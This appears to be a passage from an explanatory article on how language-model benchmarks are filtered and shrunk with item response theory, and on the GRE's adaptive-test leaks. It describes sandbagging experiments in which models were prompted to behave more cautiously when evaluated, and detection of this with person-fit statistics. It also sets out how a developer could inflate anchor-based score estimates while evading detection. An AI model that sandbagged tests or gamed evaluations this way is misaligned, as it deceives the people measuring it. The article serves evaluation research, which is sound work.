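A and E each pass five of the eight items in the full pool. When A is on the panel, the filter keeps items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and A scores 25% to E's 50%. When E is on the panel instead, the filter keeps items 1, 2, 3 and 5, and A scores 50% to E's 25%.

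The same argument works for any panel, threshold and pool of items. Replacing A with an outsider can change the fate of an item only where the other members sit at the threshold and A and the outsider disagree. The items that leave the test are ones A failed, and the items that enter are ones A passed. Taking zeros out of an average and putting ones in can never lower it. The gain for A from giving up its seat is

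(e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

Here n is the number of items kept when A is on the panel, e is the number of those dropped when A is removed from the panel, l is the number added, and s is A's score on the selection made without A. Every term is zero or positive. In the example the gain is (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.25, the difference between 25% and 50%.

The proof assumes that the answers used as votes to filter the items are the same answers that are scored. If A takes the test again and answers differently, it may do better or worse. Filtering against a single model is the extreme case. BERT, for example, scored zero on the Adversarial NLI items that had fooled it.

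The simplest precaution is to leave the models used for filtering out of the results. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) does this for QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages. Its filter hides the passage and drops any question that at least two of three models still answer correctly. This removed 49.7% of the questions, against 15.6% expected from guessing. Because the filter guarantees that these three models score low without the passage, the paper reports scores for the other eight models. However, all three filtering models are from Google, and leaving them out doesn't correct the scores of any related models that share their weaknesses.

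### How large the penalty is

The algebra gives the direction of the penalty but not its size. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, estimated the size from archived results alone. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and selected items using the published voting rules. Li then replaced one member with an outside model and recorded the removed member's score on the new selection. For comparison, Li kept that member on the panel, replaced a different member with the same outside model, and recorded the first member's score again. The penalty is the difference between the two scores, which excludes most of the effect of adding a new model to the panel.

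On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points with 8 voters and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points with 8 voters and 1.03 with 64. Larger panels reduce this loss because each vote decides fewer items. The loss was roughly inversely proportional to panel size on BigCodeBench but fell more slowly on MMLU. MMLU-Pro used eight voters, and a loss of four to six points is easily enough to reorder closely matched models.

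Part of this penalty is bad luck on particular answers. When a panel model happens to get an item wrong, the error counts toward keeping the item and also lowers the model's score. To measure how much of the penalty would remain with new answers, Li used BigCodeBench's two prompt formats, which present every task as a detailed specification and as a shorter instruction in ordinary language. When Li selected items using answers to the detailed version and scored models on the short version, members of eight-model panels lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 when scored on the same answers used for selection. Across panel sizes, the first loss stayed close to a third of the second. So about two thirds of the penalty came from the particular answers, and the rest reflected weaknesses that the model showed in both formats. Because the formats share the same tasks, this is a weaker test than a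 fresh set of problems would be.

Models from the same line, meaning those with a common name such as Qwen or Mistral, may also share weaknesses that persist across formats. Li tested this with seven lines. For each line, Li built eight-model panels with four members from that line, and matching panels that kept one of the four and replaced the other three with models of similar strength from other lines. Models from the line that were never on a panel scored 0.66 points lower on the items chosen by the panels with four members from their line, relative to comparable models from lines whose panel members had not changed (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect was detectable in every line except Mistral.

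Li had decided beforehand to count an effect as material only if it was at least one point, and this one is smaller. It may understate how much related models lose, though, because even the more varied panel included one model from that line. Using a bigger panel doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In Li's larger random panels, the part of the penalty that came from a model's own vote shrank, but the part that came from other members of its line did not.

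Li notes some limits to these experiments. Li drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark designers choose theirs, often from models that are cheap to run. The archives hold one run per model and prompt format, and Li identified the model lines from model names without checking the weights. The data come from only two benchmarks, and the analysis of filtering by models is exploratory.

Even so, the own-vote penalty suggests that a developer could easily make a new model look stronger by comparing it with the models that did the voting, without seeing the items in advance or training on them. A developer could do this innocently, since panel models tend to be popular and are therefore natural points of comparison.

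### The order of models on MMLU-Pro's questions

Random panels show what a filter can do. To study MMLU-Pro's actual filter, Li matched the benchmark's questions by text to the original MMLU and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions remained. Li then used archived runs of the original four-option version to compare how models ranked on those questions and on all of MMLU. The eight models' votes are not public, and the release doesn't distinguish questions removed by the filter from those removed by expert review, so the comparison reflects the combined effect of both steps.

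Five of the eight panel members had archived runs. On the surviving questions, these five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than expected from their overall accuracy, based on similar systems not used in the filter. Llama-2-13B lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7B lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained about one. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options, a similar calculation gave an average loss of 1.57 points, but 14% of same-sized groups of systems not used in the filter showed a loss at least as large, so this result could easily be due to chance.

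To see whether filtering changed the ranking, Li first compared these five models and 70 systems not derived from any panel member, which make 2,775 pairs. In 261 pairs, the system that scored higher on all the questions scored lower on the surviving ones. Random selections of the same size and subject mix changed the order of only 16 to 39 pairs. But after correcting for the number of pairs, Li found none in which both leads were too large to attribute to the sampling of questions.

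Most of the changes in ranking came from weak systems. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full MMLU scored between 24% and 27% on the surviving questions, where guessing would score 25%, so their order there was largely noise. Phang and colleagues had explained the reshuffling in their own filtered tests the same way.

Li therefore also compared the results with those from random selections of questions matched on subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer. The table uses a somewhat different set of pairs, because Li estimated the questions' difficulty from systems other than those being compared.

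| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Pairs that changed order | Range in matched random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems not derived from the panel | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| The same, both scoring at least 30% on the surviving questions | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| A Llama-2-7B descendant and a system not derived from the panel | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

Among the stronger systems not descended from panel members, filtering changed the order no more than random selection would have. Llama 2 descendants, which other developers had made by further training Meta's models, fared much worse. When Li added 79 descendants of panel members to the full comparison, 36 reversals became clear enough to establish. In all 36, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. The Llama 2 line had accounted for four of the panel's eight votes.

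This fits the idea that a concentrated panel puts models related to its members at a disadvantage, but it doesn't prove it. The expert review may have contributed, and the matched selections were still up to about two points easier than the real one. Li also chose the 30% cut after seeing the results. The effect is of little concern when comparing two strong, unrelated models on MMLU-Pro, but there is good reason to check the ranking on another test when comparing a Llama 2 derivative with a rival.

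BigCodeBench-Hard did better. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 ranked in a different order on the 148 hard tasks than on the full set. Random selections of 148 tasks changed the order of between 615 and 975 pairs, and Li did not establish any reversals. The subset's small size is enough to explain these changes.

### Items that favor one model family

Filtering can penalize relatives of the panel models because models of one family tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Psychometricians call the item-level effect differential item functioning (DIF), which means that two groups of test-takers with the same overall ability have different chances of passing an item. They developed the idea largely to look for exam questions that unfairly disadvantage one group of candidates.

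Suppose Llama-derived and Qwen-derived models both average 60% on a test, but 75% of the Llama models and 45% of the Qwen models pass a certain item. That item favors Llama. Other items may favor Qwen, and these differences can cancel out over the whole test. Filtering against a panel made up mostly of Llama models would tend to remove the items that favor Llama and keep those that favor Qwen, so the filtered test would tend to favor Qwen.

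Such items seem to be common. Li describes a study by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), who matched descendants of Llama and Qwen on total score and found large DIF on more than a third of the items in five of six benchmarks. They also found two item features that predicted which family would benefit. By sorting new questions on those features, they could turn a near-tie into a lead of six to eleven points for either family on two of the benchmarks. A developer who chose the questions could produce a lead of that size without improving its model.

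How well an item separates stronger from weaker models can also depend on which model family it is tested on. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models from weakest to strongest and ran each one on every item twenty times. They flagged an item if weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance would readily explain. With six Qwen2.5 models, they flagged 3.79% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which is within the 5% false-alarm rate their threshold allows, but the figure rose to 28.13% with a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. Models from one family that differ mainly in size may simply be easier to rank. Still, a designer who tested GSM8K only on Qwen2.5 would not have seen that more than a quarter of its items can be flagged when the models come from different companies.

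### Choosing with one half, scoring the other

If a model suffers from its own vote, one remedy is to keep the models that choose the items apart from the models that the items will score. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this in a study of five benchmarks and five model families. They divided the models by owner, the account that had released them, so that no owner had models in both halves. The procedure then ran as follows:

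1. In one half, they estimated how much each item favors one family over another, after adjusting for the models' abilities. The adjustment allows for several kinds of ability, because a family that is strong in mathematics should do well on mathematics items without anyone calling them biased.
2. Within each subject and band of difficulty, they kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families. They weighted these so that every subject and band counted as much as before.
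3. They scored the other half of the owners' models on the selected items, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, but the order of closely matched models was less stable. The table shows the share of pairs that changed places on the family-neutral items and, for comparison, on random selections of the same length and mix. Each pair consists of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

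| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Changed places on family-neutral items | Changed places on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When two models were nearly tied on the full MMLU-Pro test, their order there predicted their order on the family-neutral items barely better than chance. No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show a hidden bias toward any one family.

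It also doesn't make the second order the correct one. Zheng and Yang say that their selected items do not define a better test, and that the differences between families may still include real differences in ability. Families cannot be the whole explanation, because in the four benchmarks with a clear effect, near-tied models of the same family also changed places about ten points more often than on random items. With another statistical method of adjusting for ability, the excess over random selections shrank but persisted in the same four benchmarks. The safest conclusion is that a lead of less than one point between models of different families often depends on which items are in the test.

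Splitting by owner removes the own-vote penalty, because no model helps to choose its own items, but it may not remove the penalty for related models. Many owners release models built on the same Llama or Qwen base, so models that share a base can end up in both halves, and Li notes that nobody has measured how much of the effect passes between them. Splitting by base model would deal with this more directly, but it requires reliable records of which base each model was built on. Splitting also gives the two halves different selections of items, so a designer who wants a single league table has to put both sets of scores on the same scale.

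Li recommends that designers publish which models are on the panel, the model family each belongs to, the voting rule, including how it handles ties, and every model's result on every candidate item, including the items the filter removed. Li also recommends reporting scores for the panel's models and related models separately from those of other models. With the votes of MMLU-Pro's eight panel models on each item, Li could have separated the effect of the filter from that of the expert review.

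## tinyBenchmarks and its successors: small fixed sets of informative items

Some researchers look for a small set of a test's items that predicts the full score, rather than making the test harder as MMLU-Pro's filters do. They do this mainly to reduce the cost of testing. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that running one model on HELM, a large suite of language tests, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or more than $10,000 in fees. Developers often repeat such runs to follow a model through training or to compare prompts. The tinyBenchmarks method estimates a model's score on all of MMLU from 100 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points.

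### From 14,042 questions to 100

Maia Polo and colleagues chose their items from results that were already public. They downloaded the item-by-item results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the company Hugging Face. It covered six tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with about 29,000 items in total. They used three quarters of the models to choose the items and the rest to check the estimates. The method has four steps:

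1. **Fitting.** They fit a version of the two-parameter model in which each language model has several abilities instead of one. The chance that a model passes an item is 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β)). Here θ lists the model's abilities, α lists how heavily the item draws on each of them, and β makes the item harder or easier overall. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that gave the best predictions.
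2. **Clustering.** Each item now has a short list of numbers, its α and β. A standard algorithm called K-means sorts the items into 100 groups with similar numbers. Models that pass one item in a group should tend to pass the others.
3. **Choosing anchors.** The item closest to the center of each group becomes its anchor. The anchor's weight is the group's share of the benchmark.
4. **Correcting the estimate.** A new model answers only the anchors. The weighted share it gets right is a first estimate of its full score. The same answers also give an estimate of its abilities, from which the fitted model predicts its chance of passing every item it has not seen. Averaging the real answers and these predictions gives a second estimate, and the final figure is a blend of the two.

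Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items falls into groups of 500, 300 and 200. A model that passes the first and third anchors but fails the second gets a first estimate of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. One answer stands for hundreds of items here, which is why the correction helps. The blend gives the first estimate a weight of

λ = b² / (b² + σ²/4n)

and the second a weight of 1 − λ. In this formula n is the number of anchors, σ² is the variance of a model's answers across items, and b is the typical error of the fitted model's predictions. The 4 reflects an assumption that anchors are twice as precise as random items. With 100 anchors, a variance of 0.2 and a typical error of two points, λ is 0.44, so the two estimates count about equally.

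On MMLU, the error for a single model stayed below four points, except for one extremely weak model. By comparison, for a model that scores 70%, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and matching the anchors would take roughly 330 random questions. The method also worked when the newest models were held out. But an average error of two points is too large to rank models that are within a point of each other, as many on a leaderboard are.

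Maia Polo and colleagues also tried a simpler method that groups items directly by which models answered them correctly. Its estimates became clearly less accurate on 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance, while the anchors based on IRT lost little accuracy. The researchers still expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but pass complicated ones, and after a rapid rise in capabilities. They recommended periodically updating the anchors with results from newer models. This advice is especially relevant now because the sets they released use results from models from early 2024 or before.

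### Representative items and informative items

The anchors represent the whole benchmark, so even a group of items that nearly every model passes gets an anchor, because those items count towards the full score. Someone who mainly wants to rank models would rather replace that anchor with an item that separates them.

Several later projects shrank benchmarks with IRT or similar models. Metabench (2025), by Kipnis and colleagues, cut six capability benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items, according to the 2026 blog post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines discrimination differently from IRT. It assumes that a model either knows or doesn't know the answer to an item, and measures how much more plausible the model rates the correct answer when it knows it than when it doesn't. On five benchmarks, items with high discrimination reproduced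 the full rankings better than other items. In the best case, 2.5% of the items were enough to estimate the full score accurately.

Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark rankings appeared earlier, also compared ways of choosing items. Their system, PSN-IRT, uses one small neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate each item's properties. They applied it to 41,871 items from eleven benchmarks. They ranked the strong models on different selections of items and compared each ranking with one based on people's preferences between models' answers. The table gives the agreement as Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

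| Items used | Kendall's τ among strong models |
|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.38 |
| 400 with the most information | 0.71 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.90 |

The most discriminating items did badly because they were too easy. The strong models' scores on them had a variance of zero to four decimal places. Few items in the collection had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. A model with an ability of 3 passes an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2 about 98% of the time. Choosing items by information avoids such items because information also depends on difficulty.

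The rise from 0.24 to 0.90 is weak evidence about how the best selection would rank new models, because it comes from a small group of models that also supplied the item estimates. The values fit a comparison of seven models, which make 21 pairs. The full collection would then put eight pairs in the wrong order and the best selection one.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, build a fixed set by adding one item at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. This rule favors items suited to the models that the set measures least precisely. One extra unit of information cuts a model's standard error from 1 to 0.71 if the set has one unit for that model so far, but only from 0.33 to 0.32 if it has nine. Ranking items by their total information across models, by contrast, can fill the set with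 items that all suit the same level of ability. On six safety benchmarks, fixed sets used 80% to 99.8% fewer items and still closely reproduced the rankings of models not used in the selection.

### What "ability" means on a safety test

On a mathematics test it is natural to read θ as skill, but a safety test may have no right answers in that sense, so "ability" there means a tendency to behave in the way the benchmark rewards. Spagliardi and colleagues count a safe response as a pass and call θ a model's latent safety ability. On WMDP, which asks about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, a model passes an item by getting the question wrong.

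The ability estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two AI systems with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. In the two-parameter model, once the item parameters are fixed, the estimate depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items a system passes. Passing an item with a discrimination of 2 adds four times as much to that sum as passing one with a discrimination of 0.5.

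Spagliardi and colleagues report that estimated ability, θ, separates models whose safety scores are all near the ceiling. On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models score above 95%, but their θ values range from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. The raw scores already separate a model scoring 95.7%, which gives 43 unsafe responses, from one scoring 99.9%, which gives one. Converting these two scores to log-odds, the scale of the two-parameter model, puts them 3.8 units apart without any information about the items.

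In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the largest study of this kind, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation in these abilities. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warned that the names only summarize which benchmarks go together.

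A single safety score can mislead when models differ in how strictly they refuse requests. Models score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. The abilities measured by the first two have a correlation of 0.89, while their correlations with the ability measured by OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more of everything gains on the first two and loses on the third. Its average across the three would rise, although it had only become more cautious.

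Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor, 75 in all, or about 1.5% of the usable items. On models not used to select the items, the fixed tests had lower error than random sets of the same size, by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. When they estimated one combined score for all eight benchmarks, the fixed test beat random items at sizes from 10 to 50, but random items did better at larger sizes. Tests that choose each item according to a model's earlier answers needed only 1% to 3% of the items on some individual benchmarks.

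### Answer patterns that reveal a changed model

A fitted IRT model also predicts how likely an AI system of a given ability is to pass each item. Suppose a system should pass an easy item with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.2. The probability of passing only the easy item is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability of passing only the hard item is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Both patterns score one out of two, but the first is 36 times as likely. Person-fit statistics extend this calculation to a whole test and flag systems whose answers are improbable given their ability.

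Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents how it normally behaves when it recognizes a test. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs that changed one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of the runs that were cautious on every item, because a model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary one with a higher ability.

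In that case, it works better to estimate the model's ability from 40 items and compare it with the earlier value, which caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. The team could also distinguish models of similar ability by their individual answers. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had abilities too close for a 40-item test to separate, but half of these 41 pairs disagreed on more than 1,000 items. Checking individual answers can therefore reveal when a company has silently replaced the model behind an online service. With 500 items, the team correctly identified 13 of 14 models from fresh answers.

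All the sandbagging in these experiments came from prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to misbehave might be harder to catch, but they did not test models trained to evade the checks.

### How far to trust the item estimates

AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, whereas human exams typically have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how this difference affects estimates of item parameters and model abilities. The study simulated responses using realistic values from six benchmarks, then checked whether four estimation tools could recover those values. The tools included variational inference, which tinyBenchmarks uses, and the neural method behind PSN-IRT. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools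 sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Zhou and colleagues refitted PSN-IRT on part of the item pool and found that their item estimates were fairly stable, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. They used the same twelve models throughout, so this check couldn't reveal the problem that Jiang, Kwon and colleagues describe.

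Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in real data that items chosen for high discrimination lose much of it when re-estimated on other models. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated those items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. An item can rank at the top partly by luck, and that luck does not carry over to other models. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%, so a list of the "most discriminating" items made without such a penalty deserves little trust. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a warning that even 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. It follows the sensible advice to generate artificial answers from the fitted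 statistical model, fit the model again to those answers, and check whether this recovers the original parameters.

Scores from smaller sets depend more on which items are included. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) drew five different subsets at each of two sizes from BBQ, a text benchmark for social bias, and BBQ-V, its counterpart with images. For one model on BBQ-V, the standard deviation of accuracy across subsets rose from 0.8 points with half the questions to 2.9 with about an eighth. On BBQ, it stayed below 0.6 for all three models tested. These subsets were balanced by category and not chosen with IRT, so good anchor items might give more stable scores. But an eighth of BBQ-V is about 250 questions, more than twice as many as tinyBenchmarks uses for MMLU.

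*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which random items combined with regression beat most methods that choose items by IRT or by models' confidence. Estimates from the chosen items became less accurate when new models outperformed the old ones, which is when people want to use such items.

Models may also differ on an item for reasons unrelated to the skill it should test. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method places models and items on a map, where a model does better on the items closest to it than its overall performance would suggest. Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. In a yes-or-no task called Navigation, the map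 separated the 145 items whose answer is "No" from the 105 whose answer is "Yes". Two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers on the whole collection, but on one multiple-choice task the first led by about 30 points when the correct option was A, and the second led by about 35 when it was C.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from such tendencies. In one case, two models differed by 14 correct answers out of 5,761, and removing this part of their scores moved them hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. On four benchmarks, the grouping by correct answer was stronger when the evaluator scored option labels such as A and B than when it scored the text of the options, so part of the grouping comes from the testing procedure.

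Their statistical model gives every item the same discrimination, so they didn't measure how these habits affect discrimination directly. But if stronger models favor option C more than weaker ones do, items whose correct answer is C will look more discriminating than they should. Clustering may also group items by their correct answers, in which case the anchors may represent habits instead of skills.

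### A rule that came to prefer a contaminated benchmark

Smola studied how to choose whole benchmarks, rather than individual items, that predict a model's scores on the remaining benchmarks. He compared coverage rules, which choose benchmarks that represent the others well, with an entropy rule, which repeatedly adds the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst. One coverage rule, facility location, takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark and maximizes the sum of these correlations. The sum is submodular, meaning that adding a benchmark helps less as the selection grows, so adding the benchmark that raises the sum most at each step achieves at least 63% of the highest possible sum.

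Five of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen by facility location, explained 91.9% of the variance in held-out models' scores on the other subjects, compared with 91.3% for five chosen by entropy and 89.0% for five chosen at random. The choice of rule made little difference here, but it mattered much more when Smola simulated contamination. He raised the scores of a random group of models on one benchmark, then ran every rule again. In the strongest version, he raised the scores of 30% of the models by a fifth of the scale.

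The entropy rule then moved the inflated MMLU subject from last place in its selection order to a median of tenth. On a collection of tests for text-embedding models, it selected the inflated benchmark among its first five in 90% of the simulations. Contamination had made the benchmark harder to predict from the others, and the entropy rule selects benchmarks that are hard to predict. Facility location never selected an inflated benchmark among its first five, and it moved the inflated MMLU subject from third place to a median of fourteenth.

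The simulation inflated randomly chosen models' scores on whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show what happens when models memorize single items. If a random set of models has memorized an item, its correlation with ability will usually fall, and a rule that selects discriminating items will tend to exclude it. If mostly strong models have memorized it, it will look more discriminating and be more likely to be selected.

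### Learning ten anchors

A good selection rule may avoid items that have already leaked, but it can't stop a developer from training on the chosen ones afterwards. Suppose a test estimates the MMLU score from 100 equally weighted anchors, and a developer trains a model on ten that it used to get wrong. If the model learns them and nothing else, the estimate rises by ten points. The true score rises by only 0.07 points, because the ten questions are 0.07% of MMLU's 14,042. To gain ten points on the full test, the model would have to get about 1,400 more questions right.

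The anchors in tinyBenchmarks have unequal weights, so a developer can gain more by choosing which ones its model learns. Learning ten failed anchors that represent the largest groups of items would raise the weighted estimate more than learning ten typical ones. The IRT correction would not remove the gain. In the simplest IRT model, where all items have the same discrimination, the estimated ability is the one at which the expected number of correct anchors equals the actual number. Ten more correct answers on 100 anchors therefore raise the predicted pass rate on the anchors by ten points, and on the whole benchmark by about as much if the anchors represent it well. If systems are ranked by ability in the two-parameter model, the most discriminating items count most, so a developer also has reason to choose those.

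No published study seems to have tested this by training a model on a released anchor set and then comparing its estimated and full scores. Smola's simulation and the sandbagging experiments come closest, but neither involved training on test items. The arithmetic gives the size of the gain only if the model learns the ten answers without improving on the other questions. Some of what it learns might carry over to similar questions, which would make the estimate less wrong.

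An occasional run on the full benchmark would reveal a gap of this size, and Smola recommends such runs for the same reason. It would not reveal that a developer had trained on all of MMLU, because both scores would rise together. Testers could also draw a new item from each group every time, since a group averages about 140 MMLU questions, but they would lose some precision because the new items would usually represent their groups less well. Person-fit might catch a model that passes the hardest anchors while failing easier ones, but a developer could avoid detection by training on the easiest anchors that the model had failed.

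### Should developers publish results for every item?

All these methods depend on item-level results, which are often hard to get. In *Position* (April 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluation cannot become a rigorous science without such data, and they want its release to become standard. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a shared repository for these results, and describes the cost of collecting them as a frequent bottleneck for research that uses IRT.

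A developer can fit an IRT model to the same public response matrix, find the most informative items, and train on them if their text is public too. But keeping the matrix secret offers little protection on a public test like MMLU, because a large developer can build its own by running dozens of open models. Secrecy would mostly hinder outsiders who want to find errors in the answer key, measure the effect of a filter or check whether a model has changed.

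With private questions, testers can publish each model's results under anonymous item numbers. Outsiders could then estimate difficulty and discrimination and look for unusual answer patterns, while developers would have no question text to train on. However, outsiders could not read a suspicious item to see whether its answer key is wrong, so the testers would have to review flagged items themselves. The case for releasing item-level results is therefore strong for both public and private tests. An official ranking based on a small, fixed set of public questions is best avoided, because a developer can learn both which answers count and what they are.

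## The computerised GRE and adaptive tests for language models

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the test-taker's earlier answers, so different test-takers see different items. In principle, this makes it harder to game than a fixed set of 100 anchors, and it also needs fewer items per test-taker. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions, adopted this method in the 1990s and soon had a security failure.

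### Two steps of an adaptive test

The software estimates the test-taker's ability, gives the unused item with the most information at that estimate, and updates the estimate from the answer. It repeats the last two steps until it has given a set number of items or the estimate's standard error is small enough.

Suppose a bank holds five invented items, and a test-taker starts with an estimated ability of 0, the average. The information columns use the two-parameter formula, a²P(1 − P).

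| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | already used |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Item 1 gives the most information, so it comes first. If the test-taker answers it correctly, the ability estimate rises to 0.52. This figure combines the answer with a starting assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without that assumption, one correct answer would push the estimate to infinity. At 0.52, item 2 gives the most information, so it comes next. A correct answer raises the estimate to 1.10, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.31.

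Item 5's difficulty is almost equal to the new estimate, but the item provides less than a third as much information as item 2. An item with a discrimination of 1 never provides more than 0.25 units of information, so item 1 provides more than any such item for anyone within 1.3 units of its difficulty, or about 80% of test-takers if abilities follow the bell curve. The rule therefore keeps choosing the few items with the highest discrimination and never chooses some of the others. Exposure, the share of test-takers who see an item, is 100% for the opening item if everyone starts from the same estimate.

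### How test-takers copied the GRE

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, introduced the adaptive version in November 1993. The paper test took place four times a year with new questions each time, while the computer test ran almost every day and reused its questions.

Kaplan Educational Centers, a test-preparation company, heard from clients that lists of questions might be available. In 1994 it sent about 20 employees to take the computer test once each and remember what they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan had not even assigned each person certain questions to memorize. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by a group critical of standardized exams, cites court documents showing that ETS had used one bank of questions from November 1993 to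 September 1994 and a second for the next three months.

ETS said it had no evidence that real candidates had cheated. Its president, Nancy Cole, pointed out that coaching firms had commercial reasons to want computer testing to disappear. But ETS halted the test for the last week of December 1994 and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to copy questions again. The judge nevertheless found that Kaplan had shown that some questions reappeared often enough to make cheating possible. ETS had since corrected this.

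A simple calculation shows why reducing exposure helps, and why it may not help enough. If an item's exposure is r, the chance that at least one of k independent test-takers sees it is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If 20% of test takers see an item, there is a 99% chance that at least one person in a group of 20 will see it. Cutting exposure to 5% reduces that chance to 64%, but in a group of 100 it is 99% again. Before the launch, a test designer at ETS warned that no amount of exposure control could stop an organized group from memorizing and sharing items, according to a document that FairTest quotes.

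The internet later made such groups easy to form. In August 2002, ETS announced that it would suspend the computer test in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from October 1. ETS blamed websites where test-takers posted questions and answers from memory. Its press release appears in *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on CERNET, China's education network. Average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002).

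The evidence for a leak was strong. ETS compared more than 40 countries and found suspicious rises only in these places. The Associated Press' *GRE Probe Reveals Online Answers* (2002) reports that scores rose sharply only on the verbal part. Better English teaching would hardly have raised a national average by 100 points so quickly. But no one could tell from the averages which candidates had cheated, so honest applicants lost credibility too.

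About 55,000 people a year took the test in the affected places. ETS offered them two paper sessions, in November 2002 and March 2003, and retired each form after one use. Asked about securing the computer version there, an ETS vice president told The Dartmouth, "We couldn't find any solutions." The computer test continued everywhere else, although anyone who read Chinese or Korean could open the websites. Han (2011) reports in *New GRE to be launched in August* that adaptive testing returned to the region only with a revised GRE in August 2011.

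### Capping exposure and saving the steepest items

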